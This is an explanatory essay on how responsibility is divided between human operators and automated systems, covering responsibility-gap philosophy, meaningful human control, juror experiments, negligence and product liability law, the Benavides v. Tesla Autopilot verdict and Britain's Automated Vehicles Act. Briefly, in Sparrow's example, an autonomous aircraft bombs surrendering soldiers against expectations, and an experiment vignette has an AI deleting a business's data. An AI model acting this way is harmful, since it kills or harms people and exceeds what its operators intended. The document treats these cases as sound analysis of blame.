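The person's share of the information is higher when the combined estimate is closer to their own. In one example, a machine signals that an object is a target. The signal alone implies a 72% probability that it is one, and the person's own observation implies 1%. The combined estimate is 8%. Its distance is 0.58 from the machine's estimate and 0.16 from the person's, so the person's share is 79%. The person rejects the signal, but the object turns out to be a target.

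For the second measure, the authors take the expected value of each action, U, and calculate:

Reasonableness = e^U(chosen action) / e^U(best action)

With the example's payoffs, rejecting the signal had an expected value of 7.6 and accepting it had −8.4. Rejecting it was therefore the best action and scores 100%, even though it turned out to be wrong. The person acted perfectly reasonably despite contributing most of the information behind a harmful mistake.

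This improves on the average, but the reasonableness score depends on the units used to measure value. An action worth one dollar less than the best one scores e⁻¹, or 37%. If the analyst counts in cents, the same action scores e⁻¹⁰⁰, which is practically zero. The ranking of actions stays the same, but the percentage means little unless everyone agrees on a scale.

The measure also takes the person's information as given. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator in the Tempe crash, was looking down until about a second before impact, and the car had given her no alert. If an analyst considered only what she knew two seconds before impact, doing nothing could count as reasonable. The analyst would have to score her earlier decision to look away from the road separately.

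Another approach counts options instead of using probabilities. Feasible action-space reduction measures how far one agent's move restricts another's choices. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (2026) defines it for single agents and then extends it to groups. If a cyclist would have had eight feasible moves after a car's reference action, but has only six after the car's actual one, the car's score is (8 − 6)/8, or 25%. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) extends the measure from moves on a grid to continuous movement. The measure suits traffic much better than alarms, and the result depends on which reference action the analyst chooses.

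### What a score can decide

The ResQu score is most useful before anyone deploys a system. If a government promises that a person will control a weapon, but the person's theoretical share of responsibility is 2%, the promise is misleading even if the person presses a button before every shot. Designers could then give the operator an independent source of information, or admit that the machine makes the decisions.

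However, requiring a minimum score would be a mistake. In the inspection experiment, replacing the good classifier with the poor one would raise a poor inspector's theoretical share from 12% to 69%, but more defective items would reach customers. Douer and Meyer recognise that keeping people involved can make a system perform worse, and leave regulators and designers to weigh this case by case.

The score also cannot determine who is to blame, though Douer and Meyer hope it will inform courts that divide fault between several parties. An operator who is supposed to check every alert but approves them all without looking has a measured share of zero because of that negligence. The theoretical score may reveal the problem, since an attentive operator with the same abilities might have had a share of 47%. But the gap between the two scores could be the same for an operator with ten seconds per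 alert and one with ten minutes, and only the second would have had a fair chance to close it.

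## Whether operators can be blamed for what they could not foresee

An operator can have plenty of time, full authority and a large part in causing an outcome, and still have had no way to know what the machine would do. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines which learn in use will sometimes cause harm for which nobody, including the operator, deserves blame.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

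Matthias starts with ordinary machines. A manufacturer's operating manual describes what the machine will do in normal use, which gives the operator control of it. The manual can be unwritten, as it is for a candle. Everyone knows how a candle works, so people who burn down their own house with one are responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user could have expected it.

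He then imagines a robot pet that adjusts its walk to save battery power. It finds that galloping uses less energy, gallops around an apartment and injures a small child. The manufacturer did not program the gallop and the parents did not ask for it. The argument that nobody is to blame goes roughly as follows:

1. A person deserves blame for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen to act differently.
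2. The operator of a learning machine lacks this knowledge and control for some of the things it does.
3. The machine's makers lack them too, because its behaviour depends partly on what it has learned since it left them.
4. The machine itself cannot deserve blame.
5. So nobody deserves blame for those things.

Matthias does not defend the fourth premise, but the philosopher Robert Sparrow does in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argues that only a fit subject for punishment can deserve blame, and that punishment requires a capacity to suffer in a way that would move other people to sympathy. He doubts that any weapon will have this capacity in the foreseeable future.

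Sparrow's example is an autonomous aircraft that recognises that a column of enemy soldiers has surrendered but bombs them anyway, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be a burden. The programmers may have warned the buyers that it could choose the wrong targets. Sparrow thinks that if the aircraft learns from experience, its programmers are no more responsible for its choices than parents are for those of children who have left home. The officer who sent it did not control its choice either.

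Matthias thinks society depends too heavily on learning machines to give them up, so morality and law must find some way to deal with the gap in responsibility. Sparrow instead concludes that using autonomous weapons is unethical, because a just war requires that someone can answer for each death. He argues that an army using these weapons must either leave the victims' families with nobody to hold responsible or punish an officer unfairly.

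The argument can also apply to machines that do not learn in use, because an AI agent that stays the same between updates can still surprise both its operator and its developer. But a developer can test such an agent repeatedly before releasing it, which makes the third premise harder to defend.

### Foreseeing the kind of harm

The second premise is ambiguous, because a person can foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing the act that causes it. The parents could not have predicted the gallop, but they might well have foreseen that a robot moving around the apartment could knock over a toddler. Similarly, people would still blame a driver who sped past a school and hit a child, even though the driver did not know which child would step into the road.

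Matthias partly anticipates this objection. He discusses an elevator that learns a building's traffic patterns and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. He accepts that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without an adequate warning, but calls this a different point. He also says that statistics about how well elevators usually perform cannot settle who is responsible for one failure. He is right that taking a risk is different from choosing a harm, but people often deserve blame for taking a risk.

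A better reply is that a "kind of harm" can be described so broadly that every accident becomes foreseeable. Any machine might do something harmful, and if expecting that were enough, operators would be to blame for every accident. A reasonable test is whether the knowledge would have given the operator a reason to act differently. Parents who know that a robot may run into small children have a reason to switch it off when a toddler is on the floor. If they know only that it may do something unexpected, they perhaps have a reason not to buy it, but no reason to take any particular precaution while using it.

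Sparrow's aircraft is a harder case. An officer who knows that a weapon cannot recognise a white flag can foresee that it may attack people who surrender. But this aircraft recognised the surrender and attacked anyway. If nothing in its earlier behaviour suggested that it would do this, the officer may not have been able to foresee even the kind of harm it caused.

### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

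A drunk driver who cannot avoid a pedestrian at the moment of the crash is still to blame, because they chose to drink knowing they would drive. Under this idea, which philosophers call tracing, a person who lacks control or knowledge at the time of the harm may be responsible because of an earlier choice that put them in that position. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, extend the idea to people who use machines. For example, a pilot should check before the flight that the cockpit systems will allow them to do what they ought to do in an emergency. A pilot who could have checked but did not may be to blame later, even if by then they can do nothing.

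Under tracing, the officer in Sparrow's example seems responsible for sending the aircraft. Armies already treat artillery this way. An officer who orders a gunner to fire accepts the risk that the shell may land in the wrong place. Sparrow replies that this treats a smart weapon like a dumb one. If autonomy only meant unpredictability, he argues, more autonomous weapons would be less likely to hit the intended target, whereas their supporters expect them to be more accurate. But even if a weapon hits the right target more often than artillery, its misses can still be harder to predict.

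A more serious limit of tracing is that the earlier choice may have been a good one. Suppose a commander can destroy an ammunition depot with artillery, which would kill three civilians on average, or with an autonomous weapon, which would kill one. The commander chooses the weapon, and it hits a house for a reason nobody could have foreseen. Tracing leads back to the decision to use the weapon, but that was the better decision. The drunk driver, by contrast, is to blame because driving drunk was wrong before anyone was hurt.

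Operators often work with machines and schedules that other people chose. Tracing blame back to an earlier choice may therefore lead to the deploying organisation rather than the operator.

### Shared blame, no blame and volunteers

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that no user, developer or deployer has complete control over an AI agent, which makes it hard to blame any one individual. But several people may each deserve part of the blame. If a developer skips a test, an employer cuts training and an operator ignores a warning light, all three have done something wrong, and their lack of complete control matters little.

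Blame can be shared only among parties who were at fault. If the developer, the employer and the operator all acted reasonably, none of them is to blame, even if their actions together caused the harm. Organisations are a partial exception, because their members may together know something that no single member does. For example, an engineer may know that a delivery robot detects small children poorly, while a scheduler knows that its new route passes a kindergarten. Neither alone can foresee that the robot might hit a child there, but their employer can reasonably be blamed for not having them talk to each other.

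Some harms may be nobody's fault, and that is not necessarily a problem. Matthias gives the example of a technician on Earth who steers a Mars rover through a sandstorm with a 20-minute signal delay. If the rover falls into a hole, nobody is to blame, and society bears the loss. It is not obvious that a blameless accident is more troubling when the rover steers itself.

Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war and that sometimes nobody is responsible, but he objects to a weapon whose nature makes this typical. The difference is partly how often it happens. People may accept it as bad luck if one wrongful death in fifty has no culprit, but if half have none, the armed forces have chosen a way of fighting that regularly leaves nobody to blame. Even if the objections above do not show that someone is responsible in every case, they matter because they reduce the number of cases in which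 nobody is.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility for a weapon's actions in advance, which they call "blank check" responsibility. This partly answers Sparrow's worry about unfairness, since the person has volunteered, and it gives the victims' families someone who must answer to them. But volunteering for blame doesn't make a person deserve it, just as offering to pay for any window the local children break doesn't make a neighbour responsible for breaking it.

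### A dog, a soldier and an erratic machine

Three non-AI cases help test these positions. In the first, a police dog bites a passer-by. In the second, a soldier shoots a prisoner against orders. In the third, someone switches on a robot mower that often veers in random directions, and it injures a neighbour.

| Person in charge | Could they foresee this kind of harm? | Earlier choice to examine | Who seems to be to blame? |
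|---|---|---|---|
| Dog handler | Yes, since dogs sometimes bite | Removing the muzzle near people | The handler, if the muzzle should have stayed on |
| Commander | Only if there were warning signs | Putting this soldier in charge of prisoners | The soldier, and the commander too if there were warning signs |
| Mower's user | Yes, if they knew about the fault | Switching it on near people | The user |

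None of the three could predict the particular act, yet at least two of them may deserve blame. The mower is the clearest case. Its user should not have switched it on, because they could not predict which way it would turn. Known unpredictability can therefore be a reason to blame an operator rather than excuse them. If an employer hid the fault from the user, the employer is to blame instead.

Suppose a dog has worked calmly among crowds for eight years, then bites a child for no apparent reason. The handler had good reason to remove its muzzle, so perhaps nobody is to blame. *Operational Agency* (2026) points out that the law directs claims for harm by an animal to its owner or keeper. The victim can therefore still bring a legal claim, but having to pay compensation does not make the owner or keeper blameworthy.

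The commander's case differs because the soldier can deserve blame. If a machine had shot the prisoner, nobody would be in the soldier's place. Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make their own choices but are too young to be fully responsible for them. He thinks it is problematic to hold their commanders responsible, because the commanders do not control them. The comparison seems to support the opposite conclusion. If a commander gave a ten-year-old a rifle, most people would blame the commander for the resulting deaths, because arming the child was reckless. Sparrow's worry is more convincing when it was reasonable to send the weapon.

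*No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a paper in the same journal as Sparrow's, rejects his argument, claiming that it rests on an incoherent assumption. One way to state the problem is that Sparrow's argument requires the aircraft's choice to be real enough to relieve the officer of responsibility, but not real enough to make the aircraft responsible. His example of children suggests that this middle position is possible, but does not show that any machine occupies it.

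### Meaningful human control

These cases suggest that people can be responsible for acts they did not predict if they stand in the right relation to whatever produced them. In the debate about autonomous weapons, governments and campaigners call this relation "meaningful human control", often without defining it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven base their definition on a theory of responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people are responsible for an action if it comes from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a severe phobia may fail the first condition, because fear stops them from doing what they see they should do. A person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the result, because they chose to rely on the coin.

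Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the way in which people decide, and set two necessary conditions for control:

- **Tracking.** The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

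Tracking concerns what the system would do if things were different. If a commander wants to spare children, the system should detect children when, and only when, they are present, and hold its fire when it detects them. Good results are not enough to show that a system does this. In one experiment, a program learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by looking for snow in the background, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

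A system can fail the tracing condition even when everyone means well. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that commanders will take them into account. The commanders know that they are responsible for using it, but poor training leads them to overestimate what it can do. Nobody understands both the weapon's limits and their own responsibility for its use, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven find a responsibility gap. One could still blame whoever failed to pass on the information or arrange the training, even though the system fails the tracing condition.

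On this account, a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on does not necessarily have meaningful control, but a designer who is far away when the system acts may have it. Control also does not make a system good. A commander who deliberately uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack may satisfy both conditions, which is why the commander is to blame. Engineers can improve control by changing a system's surroundings. For example, a car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may be under control in a lane closed to them.

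The tracing condition requires only realistic foresight, because a person must understand the system's capabilities and possible effects but need not forecast each act. A surprising accident often shows that the system was not tracking the right things, and so was not under meaningful human control, but the theory does not then determine who should take the blame. It also does not specify how much responsiveness is enough. It therefore works better as a checklist before deployment than as a way to assign blame after an accident.

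### People as handlers

In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) argues that to gain the understanding they need, people who work with opaque AI systems, especially in war, should think of themselves as handlers, like the soldiers who work with combat dogs. A handler cannot look inside a dog's mind but knows from long experience when it is likely to misbehave. Wood thinks an operator likewise needs familiarity with a machine more than an explanation of how it works. He had already argued in *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024) that a soldier who can reliably predict when a simple autonomous weapon will fail may not need to know why.

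Wood proposes that handlers get to know the system by joining its training, studying the data and the mistakes it makes, and trying to trick or break it. In the field, they would decide whether to use it and could refuse if the risk to civilians was too great. Afterwards, they would help investigate failures. They would be responsible for what the system does because deciding when to "take off the leash" would be their job.

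This answer to the second premise of the gap argument is appealing because it tries to give operators foresight before making them responsible. But their responsibility has to depend on how familiar they are with the system, whatever their job title. If an army just renames its operators "handlers" and gives them a two-day course, it makes them easier to blame without giving them that foresight.

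The proposal also depends on familiarity improving prediction, which Wood does not test. He concedes in a note that pet owners are not always especially good at predicting what their animals will do. The pilots in Sarter and Woods's study could not predict what the automation would do in unusual situations, despite long experience with it. Trying to break the system might help, since it would give handlers practice with such situations.

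Wood acknowledges that machines also differ from dogs. A dog may make a mistake out of fear, which a handler can learn to recognise, whereas a machine may fail because of bad data or enemy interference. A fault in networked weapons can also spread to all of them, unlike one dog's mistake.

The biggest difference between a dog and a machine may be that a software update can change the machine's behavior overnight. Suppose an update changes what a machine does in 5% of situations, and the handler does not know which ones. The handler would need to try 59 randomly chosen situations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one change. At ten minutes each, this would take about ten hours. If the update changed only 1% of situations, it would take 299 trials, or about 50 hours. Finding one change would not reveal the others, so a handler whose machine is updated every week would not have time to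 find them all before the next update.

Wood says that handlers should know about repairs and have a say in decisions to retrain or reprogram the system, but he gives no evidence that they would remain familiar with it afterward. He also suggests pairing a handler with an AI program and moving that program between vehicles. This could preserve the handler's familiarity when a vehicle is lost, but not when someone changes the program. *Embodied AI* (2025) raises a related question about liability when a company releases a new model for existing hardware, and leaves it to policymakers.

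Developers could reduce the problem by replaying old situations with the new software and showing handlers where its behaviour differs. Handlers could also keep the old version until they have practised with the new one. If an organisation arranges neither, it has taken away some of the foresight that the handler's responsibility depends on, so it should bear more of the blame for surprises after the update.

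### The moral crumple zone

In practice, people may blame an operator whether or not the operator deserves it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people can hold an operator responsible for what an automated system did, even when the operator had only limited control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that an operator can similarly absorb blame, but that this protects the technology's reputation and harms the operator.

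Her aviation case is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. When ice blocked the airspeed probes, the autopilot disconnected and the computer stopped preventing the pilots from stalling the aircraft. One pilot pulled back on his stick, which raised the nose and led to a stall. They needed to lower the nose to recover, but the controls did not let either pilot feel what the other was doing, and at one point one was pushing forward while the other pulled back.

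The stall warning made things worse. When the nose was very high, the computer rejected the sensor readings as invalid and the warning stopped. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. The aircraft hit the water 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the probes froze.

French investigators listed poor feedback from the aircraft, inadequate training and the crew's responses among the causes, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Elish thinks certification encourages this focus on the pilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so when an accident arises from the interaction between the two, only the pilot seems to have failed.

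The pilots made serious mistakes, and Elish accepts that they had enough information to react. She claims that the blame they received was out of proportion to their control. The later conviction of Airbus and Air France supports her, though it also shows that blame can move away from the operator, even if it took 17 years. She expects crumple zones to form mainly right after a highly publicised accident. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, but the public learned of this only after months of inquiries, and press reports blamed the computer instead of the technicians.

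Elish chose her cases to illustrate the crumple zone, so they do not show how often one occurs. They do show that a crumple zone can exist alongside a responsibility gap, because the nearest person may get the blame for an accident even when perhaps nobody fully deserves it. The Uber prosecution, in which only the operator faced charges, is a less clear example because she had done something wrong.

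### Experiments on blaming people and machines

Experiments give mixed results on whether people tend to blame the human. In the driving study by Beckers and colleagues, people blamed a distracted driver far more than the car, but Meier and colleagues found that people blame whichever party broke a norm. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier driving studies that also seem to conflict. Edmond Awad and colleagues found that when a human and an automated driver shared a car and both made mistakes, people blamed the automated driver less. Matija Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more in every situation tested.

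In an experiment reported in November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues tested how people divide blame when they cannot assign any to the machine. Each of 199 Americans acted as a juror in two cases, such as one in which an AI system deleted a business's data. The jurors divided the fault among the victim, the company deploying the AI, the person using it and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

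About 36% of the jurors whose answers passed the attention checks had given the AI some of the fault in at least one case. Three jurors who began with the same division, in a case about a leaked manuscript, show how differently people reassigned it:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First juror, afterwards | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
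| Second juror, afterwards | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Third juror, afterwards | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first juror assigned all of the AI's share of the blame to the company. The second kept the other parties' shares in the same proportion to each other. The third blamed the company less than before and both people more, as Elish's idea would predict.

How common this pattern is depends on the baseline. If the baseline is that the company should absorb all of the AI's fault, the user's share rose noticeably in 48 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI. But that count includes jurors who, like the second one, merely kept the other shares in proportion. Compared with a proportional division, the user's share was higher in only 16 of 95 judgments. Every juror lost the option of blaming the AI, so no comparison group shows how many would have changed their answers anyway. The users in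 these cases had also given the AI its instructions, and jurors might assign blame differently to someone who was only supervising it.

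## How civil and criminal law treat the operator

The jurors in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment could divide the fault as they saw fit, but a real court has to apply liability rules. These rules differ greatly in how much they expect an operator to foresee. Foresight is central to a negligence case but hardly matters for an operator in a product liability case. A British Act will require almost no foresight from the person in the driver's seat while the car drives itself.

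### Negligence

People usually sue a careless operator for negligence. They have to prove four things, each as more likely than not:

- The operator owed them a duty to take reasonable care.
- The operator breached that duty by being less careful than a reasonable person would have been.
- The breach caused the harm.
- A reasonable person in the operator's position would have foreseen that kind of harm.

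The duty is rarely in dispute when the machine is a vehicle, because drivers owe a duty of care to everyone on or near the road. Breach is harder to judge. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested that someone is careless if they leave out a precaution whose burden B is less than the probability of the harm, P, times the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

Suppose a farmer supervises a robot tractor in a field with a public footpath. Closing the path for a day costs the farmer $20. If the tractor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of badly injuring a walker that day, and such an injury would cost $1 million, the expected loss is $100, so a reasonable farmer closes the path. Courts seldom do this calculation explicitly, but it shows that the farmer needs only a rough idea of the risk to decide on precautions, not a prediction of which way the tractor will turn.

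P is the probability a reasonable person would have estimated, even if the operator's own estimate was different. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the English Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent one. An operator new to a machine could similarly be liable for failing to foresee what a competent operator would have foreseen. A court can therefore find an operator negligent who is not morally to blame, because moral blame depends more on what that operator could have known.

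Two classic British cases show what courts mean by a "kind" of harm. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers had left a manhole open under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys were playing with one of the lamps when it fell into the hole and caused an explosion that badly burned one of them. Nobody would have expected an explosion, but the House of Lords allowed the claim because anyone could have foreseen that a lamp might burn a child. In *Doughty v Turner* (1964), a cover slipped into a vat of molten chemicals, which erupted a minute or two later because of a reaction nobody knew about. A splash was foreseeable, but the Court of Appeal treated the eruption as a different danger and rejected the claim.

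If victims had to prove that the exact sequence of events was foreseeable, they would almost never win, because every accident is unusual in its details. The rule would also reward operators for using erratic machines, since less predictable machines would expose them to less liability. As with moral blame, the result depends largely on how broadly one describes the kind of harm. A robot that knocks someone over because of a strange learned habit seems closer to the lamp case than to the vat case, since everyone knows that a moving machine can hit people.

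Operators who are employees rarely pay the damages themselves, because an employer is normally liable for its employees' negligence at work. But if the operator took reasonable care, the victim has to either show that the employer itself was careless, for example by giving too little training, or sue the manufacturer.

### When carelessness becomes a crime

Serious crimes usually require more than ordinary carelessness, and prosecutors must prove them beyond reasonable doubt. A person is reckless if they knowingly take a serious risk, and criminally negligent if their failure to notice one is a gross departure from what a reasonable person would do. An operator is generally neither reckless nor criminally negligent when their machine does something truly surprising.

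Some driving offences require much less. In Britain, a driver can be guilty of careless driving just by falling below the standard of a competent driver, and of speeding without being careless at all.

The known prosecutions of people supervising automated cars have not depended on whether they could predict what the software would do. In 2019 Kevin Aziz Riad's Tesla ran a red light near Los Angeles with Autopilot on and killed two people. He pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter, and in 2023 a court gave him two years' probation. In his case, as in the one where the Uber operator pleaded guilty, the foreseeable risk was that a driver who isn't watching the road will hit someone.

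### Product liability

Under strict liability, a person can be liable without having been careless. The main example here is product liability, which makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product. Florida courts use two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in another reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and not using that design made the product unreasonably dangerous.

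Neither test requires the operator to have foreseen anything, but both require the manufacturer to anticipate how people will misuse its product. If a company knows that its customers will stop watching the road, it may have to design its product with that in mind.

The operator's carelessness can still affect who pays. Many courts divide the damages according to each party's share of the fault, so a lawsuit against a manufacturer can turn into an argument about what the operator should have known.

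### The crash in *Benavides v. Tesla*

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S along Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot, which steers within a lane and controls the car's speed, was on. It limited the car to 45 miles per hour on this road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and raised the speed to 62. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it.

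The road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. The car drove straight through and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. She died, and he was seriously injured. These details come from Judge Beth Bloom's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), which decided which claims could go to trial in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida.

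The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it did not brake or sound an alarm. About 1.65 seconds before impact, Autopilot shut itself off and showed a visual alert. The car was then about 46 metres from the point of impact and would have needed about 43 metres to stop, even with immediate hard braking.

An attentive driver could easily have stopped. McGee admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, a distance the car covered in about 11 seconds. A driver at that speed who takes 2.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 370 feet (112 metres) to stop.

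### What McGee expected of Autopilot

McGee's evidence helped both sides. He said he had known that Autopilot did not make the car self-driving, that it would not stop for signs or traffic lights, and that watching for them was his job. But he also thought that if a parked car was in the way, the Tesla "would stop and not hit it". At the trial he said, "I trusted the technology too much" (Condon, 2025, *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*).

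A driver can know that a car ignores stop signs and still rely on it not to hit things. That reliance rested on a specific prediction about the car's behaviour, which was wrong.

Pressing the accelerator may have made McGee's mental model of the car wrong. A dashboard message 66 seconds before the crash warned that the cruise control would not brake, because McGee was overriding its speed limit. The accelerator thus acted as a kind of mode switch, and a driver who missed or forgot the message would have wrongly expected the cruise control to brake. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator also disabled the separate emergency brakes.

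In three months of owning the car, McGee had also received 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot shut itself off because he kept ignoring its warnings to pay attention. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and turning Autopilot on again. On the day of the crash he had had one strikeout and was one warning chime away from another. Tesla recorded all this, so it had better evidence than most about how this operator was likely to behave, but it did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

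### The verdict

According to Condon, the victims' lawyers had offered to settle for $60 million, but Tesla refused. Two claims, defective design and failure to warn, went to trial, as Midpage's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2025) recounts. In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%.

Compensation for the victims came to about $129 million. Tesla owed its 33% share, which was $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. McGee had already settled with the victims. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) describes this as the first federal jury verdict on a fatal accident involving Autopilot. In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, ruling that the evidence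 "more than supports" it.

If McGee had been the one suing, the same division of fault would have left him with nothing in most states, where drivers who are mostly at fault for their own injuries cannot recover damages. An operator's failure to foresee what the system will do can therefore free the manufacturer from all liability when the operator is the victim, but from only part of it when the victim is a bystander. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers.

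### The arguments about the verdict

Tesla argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. The victims' own experts accepted that he might have reached for his phone even without Autopilot, and that disabling Autopilot would not have stopped him from accelerating. Bloom replied in her 2025 order that an injury can have more than one legal cause. A jury could reasonably find that Autopilot had made McGee complacent, and that he would probably have paid more attention with a safer design.

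This part of the victims' case is plausible but hard to prove. Mary Cummings, one of their experts, had no study showing that Tesla drivers reach for dropped objects more often than other drivers. The laboratory evidence on complacency supports her in general, but it can't show what this driver would have done.

The two sides also disagreed about which danger Tesla had to warn of. Tesla said everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without looking. Bloom thought the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, which was less obvious. Bloom seems right, but this helps the victims only if a better warning would have reached McGee, who said he hadn't known he could read the owner's manual on the car's screen. In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, about 7%, thought the car could drive itself, which is a small share but a lot of people when the car is popular.

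The appeal, *Benavides v. Tesla*, No. 26-10858, is before the federal Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. In July 2026 several business groups supported Tesla in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They identify three features that the victims said the car should have had:

- **Geofencing**, which would have stopped drivers from using Autopilot on roads for which Tesla had not designed it.
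- **A camera that watches the driver.** Tesla's system sensed force on the steering wheel, and it detected McGee's hands there during the last 20 seconds.
- **Automatic braking** for hazards outside the car's own lane.

The groups argue that none of these was standard in 2019, so ordinary consumers would not have expected them. They also argue that Florida law judges a product by the technology of its time, and that braking for more hazards would cause more false alarms, which can lead to rear-end collisions.

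The last point is a good argument against the third feature but not against geofencing, which General Motors already used for its own driver-assistance system. Tesla's manual said that its automatic steering was only for highways and limited-access roads with a fully attentive driver, but the software let McGee use it on a two-lane county road. Even if the groups are right that no car in 2019 could have prevented the consequences of McGee's recklessness, that does not refute the claim that McGee might have paid more attention if Autopilot had been unavailable on that road.

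Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes how far companies must go to make their products foolproof as an old question. The Chamber argues that a manufacturer is not an insurer against every injury, while the victims argue that it must guard against foreseeable carelessness. Florida law contains both principles, so much depends on how foreseeable McGee's carelessness was, and Tesla had 23 recorded warnings of it.

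The punitive damages look more vulnerable than the finding of liability. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business group, points out that strict liability requires no fault, while punitive damages in Florida require clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. It also cites a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeal court rejected punitive damages against Tesla, on facts the group calls materially similar. But Tesla's conduct in the lawsuit did not help its case. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the judge sanctioned the company for "willful" violations after a researcher recovered crash data that Tesla had told the victims did not exist. Tesla has said it failed to hand over the evidence earlier by mistake, not deliberately.

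Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to reverse the judgment or at least reduce the punitive award.

| If the appeal court... | Tesla would owe about |
|---|---|
| Upholds the whole judgment | $243 million |
| Limits punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of compensation, the states' last resort | $170 million |
| Limits them to the same amount as that share, the Foundation's last resort | $85 million |
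| Removes them | $43 million |
| Rejects liability | Nothing |

The court could also order a new trial. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reports that Tesla settled another case in September 2026. Such settlements are one reason there are still so few rulings on how to divide responsibility between a driver and a partly automated car. A bill to limit manufacturers' liability for such systems died in the Florida Senate in March 2026, but its sponsor can introduce it again.

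### Britain's user-in-charge

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead has a regulator decide in advance whether a car needs watching. To count as self-driving, a car must be able to travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. Autopilot as it was in 2019 would not qualify, so a driver in McGee's position in Britain would still have an ordinary driver's duties.

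If a car does qualify, sections 46 to 49 create a new legal role, the user-in-charge, for a person who sits where they could control the car but is not controlling it while an authorised self-driving feature is on. The user-in-charge does not commit an offence because of the way the car drives. If it speeds or runs a red light, the company that obtained the authorisation has to answer to the regulator. The user-in-charge keeps the driver's duties that are unrelated to how the car drives, such as having insurance.

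When the car needs a person to take over, it issues a transition demand, and the person's immunity ends when the time allowed for responding runs out. After that, they are responsible for the driving even if they have not touched the wheel. The Act does not specify a number of seconds, whereas the UN lane-keeping regulation sets a minimum of ten.

The Law Commissions, the official bodies whose report led to the Act, proposed this rule partly because people are bad at passively monitoring a machine. A user-in-charge must stay able to notice a demand and drive, but need not foresee the demand. The Act thus largely follows Bainbridge's argument by removing the duty she thought people could not fulfil.

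When an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires the insurer to pay victims without waiting for fault to be settled. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. An owner who let the car drive itself when this was clearly inappropriate may receive less compensation, or none, for their own injuries.

Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but the government planned to finish implementing it only in the second half of 2027. The immunity protects nobody until there are authorised cars. The government planned to allow pilot driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026, under a separate permit scheme.

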